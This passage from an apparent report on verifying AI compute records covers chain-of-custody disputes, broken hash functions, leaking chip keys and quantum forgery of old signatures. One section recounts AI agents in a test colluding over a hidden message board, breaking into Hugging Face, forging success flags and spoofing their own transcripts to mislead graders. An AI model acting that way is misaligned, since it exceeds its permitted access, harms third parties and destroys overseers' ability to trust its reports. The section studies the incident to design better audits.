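The investigators conceded the gap in custody but argued that the evidence did not depend on that chain alone. Blood and urine samples taken in front of inspectors showed exposure to sarin. Samples that the Syrian government supplied also contained sarin. Laboratories found chemical traces in samples from the site that matched Syria's method of making sarin, which would have been hard for someone else to imitate. Forensic specialists examined the videos for signs of manipulation.

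This was strong evidence that sarin had been used, because a forger would have had to corrupt sources on both sides of the war. Some other records remained doubtful. Hospital records listed 57 patients as admitted before the attack, some at a hospital too far away for casualties to have reached in time. The investigators did not investigate the discrepancy further, and said they couldn't tell whether it came from staging or poor record-keeping in chaotic conditions. They didn't think it undermined their main finding.

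The Security Council never settled the dispute. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation's mandate two days before the report appeared and vetoed two more attempts to extend it in November, so the investigation ended. Russia could use the gap in custody to argue against the findings, but it could block further work without proving tampering.

An inspectorate could face a similar objection if a former employee gave it a copy of the operator's archive in 2036. The OPCW had nothing from before the attack to check the Khan Shaykhun soil against, but the inspectorate could compare the employee's files with hash roots it had received in 2026. If the files matched, their later custody would matter little. If they matched no root, the inspectorate would need independent evidence of the same run, such as power readings or cloud bills, from people who had no chance to coordinate their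 accounts.

### The logs of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is unusually similar to a dispute over compute use, because outsiders had to work out what an AI company's machines had done from logs that the company itself supplied.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved success. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for each other on a server for software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation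 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions. The reviewers could ask for more data and speak to staff, but had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's systems.

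| Supplied by OpenAI | Check by the reviewers | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.2 million message-board entries, copied on 20 July | Searched the transcripts for attempts to edit or delete messages and found none that succeeded | Agents had administrator access by 19 July and could have altered entries before the copy |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them | Subtle falsification or later editing; OpenAI's assurance that nothing had been redacted |
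| Exact times for 20 actions | Used them to test their own estimates for the other actions | Estimated times may contain small errors |

The reviewers' check on completeness would also be useful in a compute agreement. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers took 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and found the writers of only three in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, which it selected by a simple search for use of the board.

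The reviewers took a new random sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93, a likely author for six, and no author for one. If the sample was representative, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the messages came from agents outside the set. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the reviewers estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

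The test compares two sets of records from the same supplier, so it would miss activity absent from both. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything. In a dispute between states, the two sets should come from different holders, for example chip records from the operator and traffic hashes the inspectorate received at the time.

The agents had tried to falsify the transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how each agent had obtained its flag. Some agents learned to replace the process that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The reviewers found such entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were obvious, small-scale tests, though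 more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

OpenAI's incident report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' finding, which concerns the transcripts they received. The logging system may have accurately recorded output that was already false when it arrived. If so, a hash made at that moment could show only that the false output had not been changed since. The two reports appeared on the same day, and the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

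The flags meant to prove success in the test were also unreliable. Each flag was a tag made with HMAC, the keyed hash that treaty monitors have used to authenticate data. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the tags, and one confirmed that a tag it had computed from the default seed matched a real flag. If an operator left a default key in its logging devices, anyone who knew the key could forge their tags in the same way.

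Neither report describes any hashes, digital signatures or trusted timestamps that OpenAI used to fix its logs before handing them over. Wijk and colleagues discuss the integrity of the records at length, but they rely on searches of the contents and on OpenAI's statements. OpenAI writes that it preserved the storage of a compromised server on 5 July, but does not explain how anyone could later confirm that the preserved copy was unchanged. The only signatures the reviewers describe checking came from 19 agents that had published keys on the board and begun signing their messages on 13 July. These signatures covered 429 messages, under 1% of the total. Anyone able to rewrite the board could also have replaced the keys.

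Some of the strongest corroboration came from Hugging Face, the company that was attacked. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. Hugging Face held these records, so OpenAI could not have altered them to fit its own account. They confirm that the agents were involved, but not what each agent did.

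The reviewers also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. In 2036, an inspectorate with 4.32 billion records to examine would also need automated analysis. It should choose the software itself, keep a record of the settings and results, and have people or a different system check a random sample.

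No court or regulator supervised this review. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and the agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. But OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice and gave them more data each time, which greatly improved their report. A treaty inspectorate can't depend on such cooperation from an operator it accuses of cheating, so it needs a right to demand further records and to test whether it has received them all.

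### Why the cases give no failure rate

These disputes can show how custody breaks down and what the parties argue when it does, but not how often it breaks down, because they attracted attention only because something had gone wrong. Most of the IAEA's cameras are never publicly disputed, but we can't infer from this how many of their recordings are complete. The 900 Horizon convictions don't reveal how often records were wrong either, since nobody knows how many of the system's balances were incorrect.

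The 7% rate of falsified transcripts was measured in one incident in which agents were actively looking for ways to tamper, so it is weak evidence about chips that log their own activity under an operator's control. To estimate a failure rate for compute records, an inspectorate would have to test a random sample of ordinary records, including those nobody has reason to doubt.

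## Hash functions and signatures that have already been broken

Researchers who break a hash function or signature scheme usually publish the method, date and cost, and others can repeat the computation. Their attacks are therefore stronger evidence of how cryptographic protection weakens over time than the custody disputes are of how often records go wrong.

### Collisions and second preimages

In a collision attack, the attacker prepares two files with the same hash. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker starts with a file that someone else chose and has to find a different file with the same hash.

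Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages because a match between any two of the attacker's files counts. Among *q* files there are about *q*<sup>2</sup>/2 pairs, and with an *n*-bit hash each pair matches with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so a match becomes likely after roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> files. A second preimage takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. For SHA-256, that means about 2<sup>128</sup> files for a collision and 2<sup>256</sup> attempts for a second preimage, unless someone finds a shortcut.

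An accuser trying to match an incriminating file to an honest operator's hash would need a second preimage. A guilty operator needs only a collision, because it writes the record itself. In June 2026 it could prepare two training transcripts with the same hash, one describing a language model and the other a climate model. Hourly roots would normally commit it to one transcript within the hour. With a collision, it could wait until 2036, learn what other evidence the inspectorate had, and then produce whichever transcript suited it. A timestamp would not expose the substitution, because the same token would be valid for both transcripts.

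The operator would have to hide random-looking data in each file to make the hashes match. A short activity record with fixed fields has little room for this, but a transcript with terabytes of training data has plenty.

### MD5, the forged certificate authority and Flame

MD5 is a hash function from 1992 that produces 128-bit hashes. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its inner function, which processes one block of data, and in 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang found the first collision for the full MD5. According to *SHA-1 hash collision demonstrated at predicted cost levels*, a page from the signature software vendor Methics, the 2004 collision took an hour on a computer cluster, and by 2013 a single PC needed less than a second.

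Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, used a collision to forge a certificate authority. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash and had a commercial authority sign the harmless one, which was for an ordinary website. The signature was also valid for the other certificate, which all the major browsers trusted and which let its holder issue certificates for any site. The collision took a day or two on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. The researchers gave the forged certificate an expiry date in 2004 so that nobody could misuse it.

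This should not have surprised the authorities, because the theoretical version of the attack dates to 2007, according to Sotirov and colleagues. Stevens and Lenstra (2008), in *MD5 Considered Harmful Today*, complained that some root authorities were still using MD5 after years of warnings.

In 2012, security companies discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft, so Windows accepted Flame as a genuine update. The forgery was possible because a Microsoft licensing service still signed certificates with MD5. Stevens analysed the forged certificate and found that its makers had used an unpublished form of collision attack. Flame's makers were probably working for a state, so a compute agreement between states has to allow for attacks that academics don't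 know about.

### SHA-1 and the falling cost of a collision

SHA-1 dates from 1995 and produces 160-bit hashes. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin) dates the first theoretical attack on it to 2004, while *Freestart collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, 2015) dates the breakthrough to 2005. The 2015 paper was a further warning because it reported a collision in SHA-1's inner function, found in ten days on 64 graphics processors.

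Google and CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, announced the first collision for the full SHA-1 hash function in February 2017. SecurityWeek reported that it took 2<sup>63.1</sup> computations, or about 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 100 years on one graphics processor. Notes from TLSeminar, a university course, give an estimated cost of $110,000 in rented cloud computing. Threatpost's *First Practical SHA-1 Collision Attack Arrives* reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier predicted in 2012 that a collision would cost $700,000 in 2015 and $143,000 in 2018. His forecast was somewhat high but accurate enough for planning. However, he was estimating the cost of a known attack, and nobody can do that for an attack that has not been discovered.

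The 2017 method requires both files to begin the same way. In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin carried out a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as "language model" and "climate model", and computes data that make the hashes match. They made two keys for the e-mail encryption system PGP that had different owners' names but colliding certificates, so a signature certifying one key was also valid for the other. The older branch of GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, still used SHA-1 by default for such certificates. The newer branch began rejecting SHA-1 certificates after the researchers reported the problem.

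Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, estimated that the SHA-1 collision attack took about $75,000 and two months, and *Another nail in the coffin for aging hashing algorithm* puts the cost of repeating it at about $45,000. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, the disputed run of June 2026 would have cost $7.2 million, so a collision would be a small added expense for an operator.

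Gutmann objected to the claim that SHA-1 signatures offer virtually no security, because an attacker still needs those two months to prepare. An inspectorate could try to use this delay by requiring every record to contain its latest hourly random number, so that the operator would have only about an hour to find a collision. The number has to come at the beginning of the record, because these hash functions process a file from front to back, and two files that already collide will still collide if the operator adds the same number to the end of both.

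Even so, an hour may be too long. At the speed Stevens and colleagues reached in 2015, 100,000 graphics processors could perform 2<sup>63.1</sup> computations in about seven and a half hours, and today's AI chips are probably faster. A large data centre is unusually well equipped to attack a weak hash function, so a strong one is still needed even when fresh random numbers are used.

### Years of warning

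| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1992 | 1995 |
| First serious warning | 1996 | 2004 or 2005 |
| First collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| Forged certificate | 2008 | 2020 |
| Withdrawal | Some certificate authorities still used it in late 2008 | Deprecated by NIST in 2011, dropped by browsers in 2017, due to leave US government use by the end of 2030 |

Anyone who followed the research had about eight years to replace MD5 before the first collision, and about twelve to replace SHA-1, but many organisations didn't do so in that time. Two cases are too few to predict how much warning there will be before the next function is broken. The date an attack is published is also only the latest date by which someone could carry it out, and Flame showed that a state may be ahead of the published research.

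Collisions don't affect all records equally. Suppose an inspectorate received a SHA-1 root in 2010 and the operator produced the records in 2026. To cheat with a collision, the operator would have had to prepare both versions by 2010, seven years before the first public SHA-1 collision. To replace the records afterwards, it would need a second preimage. Even for MD5, attacks that find a file to match a given hash remain theoretical, including the improved ones in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026). The 2010 root is therefore still good evidence, although the operator's opponents could argue that its government had a secret attack. Renewing the protection before the first public collision would have ruled out that argument for roots received after the renewal.

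### Attacks on SHA-256

SHA-256 mixes each block of data in 64 steps, and researchers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024) note in *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* that the function is trusted because it has withstood more than twenty years of intense scrutiny.

Progress on SHA-256 collisions was slow for a decade and then sped up. In 2013, researchers could find practical collisions for 28 steps and had a theoretical attack on 31. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (2024) reported a 31-step collision that took 1.2 hours to find on 64 processor threads. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, extended the theoretical attacks by six steps, the first such advance in twelve years. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit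 of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, achieved a practical attack on 35 steps.

The best result against SHA-256 so far comes from a June 2026 preprint by Li, Liu and colleagues, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*. They estimate that a collision attack on 36 steps would take 2<sup>58.1</sup> computations, which is feasible, and that one on 38 steps would take 2<sup>104.3</sup>, about 80 trillion times as many. The 38-step attack would take 2.5 trillion times as many computations as the SHA-1 collision of 2017 and would still leave 26 of the 64 steps unbroken. The 39 steps in the title refer to SHA-512, a larger relative of SHA-256. The researchers found no effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256.

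Before SHA-1 was broken, attacks had come much closer to covering the full function than they have for SHA-256. Stevens and colleagues built on a practical attack that covered 76 of SHA-1's 80 steps and let the attacker choose the function's starting value. *New Records in Collision Attacks on SHA-2* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2024) reports a similar kind of attack on 39 of SHA-256's 64 steps. SHA-256 therefore looks like a sound choice for records made in 2026. Dividing the remaining steps by the yearly progress would not reliably predict when it will fail, because each step can be far harder than the last and a new idea can cover several at once.

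### Signature schemes attacked with the help of AI

Weaknesses in a signature scheme can emerge without years of warning, as happened with HAWK. A team that included researchers at Leiden University designed HAWK to resist quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a NIST competition for additional signature standards, and experts had examined it for more than two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack found by the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview.

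The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the model developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The person guiding it was not a specialist in this kind of mathematics. The attack exploits a symmetry that nobody had used before and reduces the work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> operations for HAWK-256, a small version intended as a target for attackers. Anthropic's program recovers such a key in just under four hours on a 96-core server. The estimate for the full-size HAWK-512 fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> operations, which is still too many to carry out.

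HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the day after the disclosure, according to Chip.pl's *Eksperci byli w błędzie przez dwa lata* (2026). The review worked as intended, since nobody yet relied on HAWK. But an inspectorate that had adopted it early would have lost much of its safety margin at once. The case also makes the MD5 and SHA-1 intervals a less reliable guide, because they date from when only people looked for such flaws.

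AI agents have also improved attacks on RSA signatures with 1,024-bit keys, which are already obsolete. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, Google DeepMind's agents cut the computation needed to forge such a signature by a factor of 1,600. The attacker has to control about half of the block that the signer signs, and the attack doesn't threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more. A second result may matter more for archives. When an attacker breaks many 1,024-bit keys together, each additional key now takes about one-thirtieth as much computation as before. An archive signed by 100,000 chips, each with its own key, would be vulnerable to this kind of attack if the keys were too short.

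### Predictable and leaking keys in Infineon chips

Even a sound algorithm gives no protection if its keys are weak. In October 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic revealed that security chips from the German company Infineon had been generating predictable RSA keys since at least 2012. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers. To save time, Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which left far too few possibilities. An attacker could therefore work out the private key from the public key alone. The researchers estimated that doing so for a 2,048-bit key would take about 140 processor-years, or roughly $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. No known attack comes close to breaking an ordinary RSA key of that length with today's computers.

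The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and Estonia suspended their certificates in November 2017. It also affected many of the chips that computers use to attest which software they have loaded.

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab found a different weakness in Infineon's chips. As in DSA, each elliptic-curve signature uses a secret random number *k*, and anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key. Infineon's signing software took slightly different amounts of time depending on *k*, and Roche could measure the difference through the chip's electromagnetic signals. An attacker needs physical access to the device, specialised equipment and considerable skill. These requirements protect someone who carries a security key in a pocket, but they are less of an obstacle to an AI operator, which has the chips in its own building for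 years.

Roche reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications. So a tribunal can't rely on a certificate issued in 2026 to show that a chip's keys will still look safe in 2036. The vulnerable keys were also in use for years before the public warning, the reverse of what happened with MD5 and SHA-1.

The predictable RSA keys have a recognisable pattern, so an inspectorate that had archived every public key could test all 100,000 in 2036 for weaknesses of this kind discovered since 2026. A key leaked through electromagnetic signals looks like any other, so testing it would not reveal the leak.

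### What a recovered key does to undated records

Suppose someone recovers the key of chip 48,213 in June 2031. The chip has signed about 2.6 million records since June 2026. A backdated forgery can now carry a valid signature too, so the signature no longer helps a tribunal tell forgeries from genuine records.

Records covered by a root from 2026 are safe from this. A record that turns up in 2036 with only a signature and a date is worth very little as evidence, whether the accuser or the operator produces it.

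The damage is greater if the key belongs higher in the certificate chain. A forger with the intermediate key for a processor family could certify processors that never existed and sign records for them, which would cast doubt on every undated attestation report from that family. A flaw common to all the chips, or a powerful enough quantum computer, would have a similar effect across the site.

Even when the records are dated, the parties have to decide when the key first became recoverable. With a flaw like the one Roche found, the operator could have extracted the key on the day the chip arrived. It could then have signed false records on another computer throughout June 2026 and had them timestamped every hour. The timestamps would prove that the records existed in June, but not that chip 48,213 made them.

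To establish the origin of such records, the inspectorate would need evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's key, such as traffic hashes from its own network taps.

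## When quantum computers could forge old signatures

No known quantum computer can recover a chip's signing key. If someone built one that could, they would need only the chip's public key, which every archive has to keep, usually in the chip's certificate, because nobody can check a signature without it. They would not have to touch the chip or find a flaw in it, so the attack would work even if the operator had scrapped the chip years ago.

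### From a certificate to a backdated record

Most attestation keys rely on elliptic curves. Here, a curve is a finite set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. The signer chooses a secret number *d*, the private key, and adds *d* copies of a fixed point *G* to get the public key, *Q* = *dG*. Shortcuts make this fast even when *d* has 77 digits, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for working out *d* from *Q*. On a 256-bit curve, that would take an ordinary computer about 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

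The mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for this problem in 1994. It uses the function F(*a*, *b*) = *aG* − *bQ*. Because *Q* is *dG*, the function equals (*a* − *bd*)*G*, so its value stays the same when *a* increases by *d* and *b* by 1. In a toy group of 11 points with *d* = 7, the pairs (0, 0), (7, 1) and (3, 2) all give the same point, since 14 wraps round to 3. Finding this repeating pattern reveals *d*, the private key.

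1. The quantum computer prepares a superposition, a single state that combines all the pairs (*a*, *b*).
2. It computes F for the whole superposition at once.
3. It applies a Fourier transform, which converts the repeating pattern into numbers that it can measure.
4. An ordinary computer calculates *d* from those numbers and checks that *dG* equals *Q*.

If the check fails, the attacker simply tries again. A related version of the algorithm breaks RSA keys.

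Suppose a forger in 2036 wants a record showing that chip 48,213 took part in the forbidden run. He recovers the chip's private key, writes "3 June 2026, 14:07, weights hash 9c41" and signs it. He can include the random number the inspectorate published for that hour, because it has been public for ten years. He then builds a new Merkle tree containing the record, recovers a timestamp authority's private key, and signs a token dated 3 June 2026, 15:00:20 for the tree's root.

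If the agreement requires tokens from authorities in two rival states, the forger also recovers the second authority's key. This requirement was meant to make him depend on help from both states, but with a quantum computer he needs only one more computation for each authority. He can forge witnesses' countersignatures and a transparency service's receipts in the same way, by recovering their signing keys. He can't, however, add his root to the lists that the inspectorate and the witnesses have held since 2026.

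The operator can't prevent this by hiding the certificates. With ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve signature, anyone who has a record and its signature can calculate a few candidate public keys, including the right one.

### Forgery by the accuser, denial by the operator

An operator could disown a genuine record if a tribunal believed that someone else had a quantum computer, whereas an accuser would need one, or an ally that had one, to fabricate a record. In 2036 the operator could concede that the signature from chip 48,213 is valid and claim that the accuser's government forged it. If the operator blamed a thief instead, the inspectorate could ask how the thief had reached the chip, but a forger with a quantum computer wouldn't need to reach it, so the operator would have no break-in to explain.

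This defence could succeed before such a machine exists, because a state that had one might keep it secret, as the makers of Flame did with their collision attack. Published research is also becoming a less complete guide to possible attacks. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group announced an attack on elliptic curves that would need far fewer computing resources than earlier ones, but withheld the details to prevent misuse.

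### Estimates for a 256-bit key

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so prone to error that designers combine many physical qubits into a single, more reliable logical qubit. Much of an attack's running time goes into Toffoli gates, basic three-qubit operations that take substantial resources to perform reliably. Estimates of an attack's requirements therefore usually start with the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates, then convert these into physical qubits and time for a particular kind of hardware.

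Google's announcement came in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026). They estimate that recovering a key on the 256-bit curve used by Bitcoin takes at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They calculate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could do this in 18 to 23 minutes. This time assumes 15 microseconds per gate, including ten for the control electronics to react and five for overhead. The other main assumptions are one error per thousand operations and a flat chip on which each qubit connects to four neighbours.

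Babbush and colleagues published a zero-knowledge proof instead of their circuits. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size and that it correctly adds curve points, the step that takes up most of the algorithm, on 9,000 random inputs. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, June 2026) gives circuits with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5 to 10% fewer gates. Ordinary computers can simulate these circuits, and Schrottenloher's also passed tests on 10,000 random inputs. The logical part of the estimate is therefore fairly well supported, but the physical part describes a machine that nobody has built.

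On the day of Google's announcement, a team from the start-up Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology published an estimate for computers that use single atoms as qubits, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The team started from Google's circuits but used error-correcting codes that pack logical qubits more densely. These codes need connections between distant qubits, which are possible with atoms because lasers can move them. Breaking one key would take about 264 days with 11,961 atoms. With about 26,000 atoms and many operations in parallel, the time might fall to ten days. Both figures assume that the machine completes a round of error checks every millisecond. The team acknowledges that a recent experiment on a smaller system needed several milliseconds per round.

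A later estimate comes from Alice & Bob, a French company that develops "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that naturally resist bit flips, one of the two basic kinds of error. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) calculate that 29,588 such qubits could recover a 256-bit key in about an hour. They assume that no bit flips occur during the computation, which for their main example, a 2,048-bit RSA key, requires a qubit to go about a hundred years between flips. A much smaller test problem requires two months, which is still far longer than anyone has measured.

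| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time for one 256-bit key | Demanding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Fewer than 500,000, superconducting | 18–23 minutes | Today's error rates on a vastly larger machine |
| Cain and colleagues, smaller machine | 11,961 atoms | 264 days | Error rate of 0.07% and a one-millisecond cycle |
| Cain and colleagues, faster machine | About 26,000 atoms | 10 days | Parallel operations that nobody has tested at this scale |
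| Pappalardo and colleagues | 29,588 cat qubits | 62 minutes | No bit flips |

Current quantum computers are much smaller. According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, Google's leading processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits. The machine in Google's estimate could therefore be nearly 5,000 times as large. Physicists have trapped an array of 6,100 atoms but have not yet computed with it. The largest demonstration of error-corrected operations that Cain and colleagues cite used up to 500 atoms.

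Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits who worked on neither study, told Physics World that Oratomic's smallest design mostly combines features that laboratories have demonstrated separately. She considers the assumptions behind the faster design more speculative. Oratomic and Alice & Bob each have a commercial interest in the type of machine they analysed, which is another reason to treat their physical estimates cautiously.

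The estimates have nevertheless fallen quickly. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes Google's figure as a roughly 20-fold reduction in the physical qubits needed to break a 256-bit curve. For 2,048-bit RSA keys, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports a drop from about 6,200 logical qubits to about 1,400. Much of this progress came from better mathematics, so a quantum computer can get closer to breaking a key without any added qubits.

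### Why a patient forger needs less

Babbush and colleagues distinguish "on spend" attacks, which must succeed within minutes while a payment is in transit, from "at rest" attacks, which target public keys that have been exposed for a long time. Archives are vulnerable to at-rest attacks. A state that plans to present a forged record in October 2036 can use a machine that takes 264 days to break a key if it starts in January.

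A forger who can wait longer could also use a smaller quantum computer. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) reduced the number of logical qubits needed to break a 256-bit curve to 835. The main term of the paper's formula gives about 1.9 billion Toffoli gates, which would take eight hours at Google's assumed speed. That would be too slow to intercept a Bitcoin payment but fast enough for any forgery of old records.

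A forger can also divide the work into shorter runs. A single uncorrected error can spoil a run, so a machine that is too unreliable for a long run might manage a shorter one. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, preprint, 25 November 2026) replaces a recent design, which uses 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million gates, with 102 separate runs, each using 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates. Measured by logical qubits multiplied by gates, each new run is 3.87 times smaller than the original, so the machine could tolerate a correspondingly higher rate of logical errors. The total work is much greater, but at 15 microseconds a gate the 102 runs would take only about five hours. The method recovered the key in all 563 trials on the Bitcoin curve, although the quantum part had to be simulated.

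### Scaling up to 384 bits

Attestation keys often use larger curves. AMD's processors, for example, sign their reports with a key on a 384-bit curve. The larger curve makes an attack far harder for ordinary computers, which need about 2<sup>192</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>128</sup>, but only slightly harder for a quantum computer.

*Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) gives logical qubit counts of 1,333 for 256 bits and 1,973 for 384 bits, an increase of 48%. Its comparison table shows nearly the same percentage increase for two older designs, which rise from 2,124 to 3,151 and from 2,338 to 3,492.

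The gate count for 384 bits follows roughly from Schrottenloher's version for arbitrary curves, which suits this purpose better than his Bitcoin version because the latter exploits a special property of Bitcoin's curve. For 256 bits, his algorithm performs 28 point additions of about 3.8 million Toffoli gates each, or 106 million in all. Two changes raise this for 384 bits:

- The key is 1.5 times as long, so the algorithm needs 44 additions. (It handles 16 bits at a time for each of two numbers, which makes 48, and it can skip four of them as before.)
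- The work in each addition grows with the square of the length, to about 8.3 million gates.

The total is therefore about 365 million gates, which would take about 91 minutes at 15 microseconds each.

His formula for space gives about 1,780 logical qubits. If the ratio of physical to logical qubits were the same as in Google's estimate, the machine would need roughly 750,000 physical qubits. This is probably an underestimate, because the longer computation would also need somewhat better error correction. Cain and colleagues' atom machine would also have to be larger, since its largest memory holds 1,480 logical qubits. But a builder who could make Google's hypothetical machine would probably not need many more years to make one 50% larger, so a 384-bit key is a poor reason to trust a signature for much longer.

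How long a forgery takes depends more on the number of keys to break than on their length. Forging one record from one chip takes one chip key, but a convincing set of records for the disputed run would need the keys of 5,000 chips. At 91 minutes each, breaking them would take one quantum computer 317 days. The forger could save most of this time by recovering the key that certifies a whole processor family and issuing new certificates for all 5,000 chips. Keys at that level are often RSA keys, which take longer to break. Cain and colleagues estimate 97 days for a 2,048-bit RSA key on a machine with about 102,000 atoms, but the forger would need to break only one.

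The inspectorate can block this shortcut by keeping hashes of the 100,000 real certificates, which take up only 3.2 megabytes. If it has held the hashes since 2026, the forger's new certificates won't match them, and the forger would have to recover the chips' own keys one by one.

### Forecasts and official deadlines

We can't predict a date from these estimates, because they give the size of the machine but not how quickly engineers will reach that size. According to Physics World, Babbush's team warned that progress depends on overcoming particular obstacles to scaling and may not be gradual. Qubit counts could therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly.

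In a survey published in late 2024 by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, about thirty experts estimated the chance that a machine able to break 2,048-bit RSA in a day would exist within ten years. Their estimates averaged roughly one in five to one in three, depending on how one interprets their answers, and they gave them before the large reductions of 2026. Pappalardo and colleagues expect that running Shor's algorithm on a 2,048-bit key as a test of real machines will become practical "in a few years", though their company hopes to sell such machines. Google aims to replace its vulnerable cryptography by 2029, which is a planning date and not a forecast that a quantum computer able to break it will arrive that year.

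Governments have set deadlines for replacing vulnerable signature methods without claiming to know when quantum computers could forge signatures. NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (NIST IR 8547), finalised on 27 October 2026, deprecates the vulnerable public-key methods, including elliptic-curve and RSA signatures, after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. A system's owner may keep using a deprecated method but has to assess and accept the risk, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*.

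| Authority | Deadline |
|---|---|
| NIST IR 8547 | Vulnerable methods deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 |
| US Executive Order 14412 | Priority federal systems: new key exchange by the end of 2030, new signatures by the end of 2031 |
| European Union roadmap, 2025 | Member states to begin by the end of 2026, finish high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by the end of 2035 |
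| UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025 | Organisations to plan by 2028, complete the most urgent changes by 2031 and finish by 2035 |

None of these timetables binds an AI operator in a foreign country, and organisations may well miss them. MeriTalk, a US news site on government technology, reports that previous changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so a similar delay would put full use between 2034 and 2044. In October 2026, US government auditors found that none of the 24 large agencies they examined had completed all three preparations they assessed.

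The timetables also do not settle whether an old signature can be trusted. MeriTalk describes a disallowed method as one that nobody may use any longer "to apply cryptographic protection". Under that rule, a signature made in 2026 would not become invalid in 2036, but a tribunal would have to decide from other evidence whether to trust it.

### Live authentication and old records

The US order gives agencies a year longer to replace signatures than to replace key exchange. The usual argument for replacing key exchange first is that a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them when a quantum computer becomes available, whereas a forged signature, such as one used to log in to a bank, is useful only once the forger has the machine.

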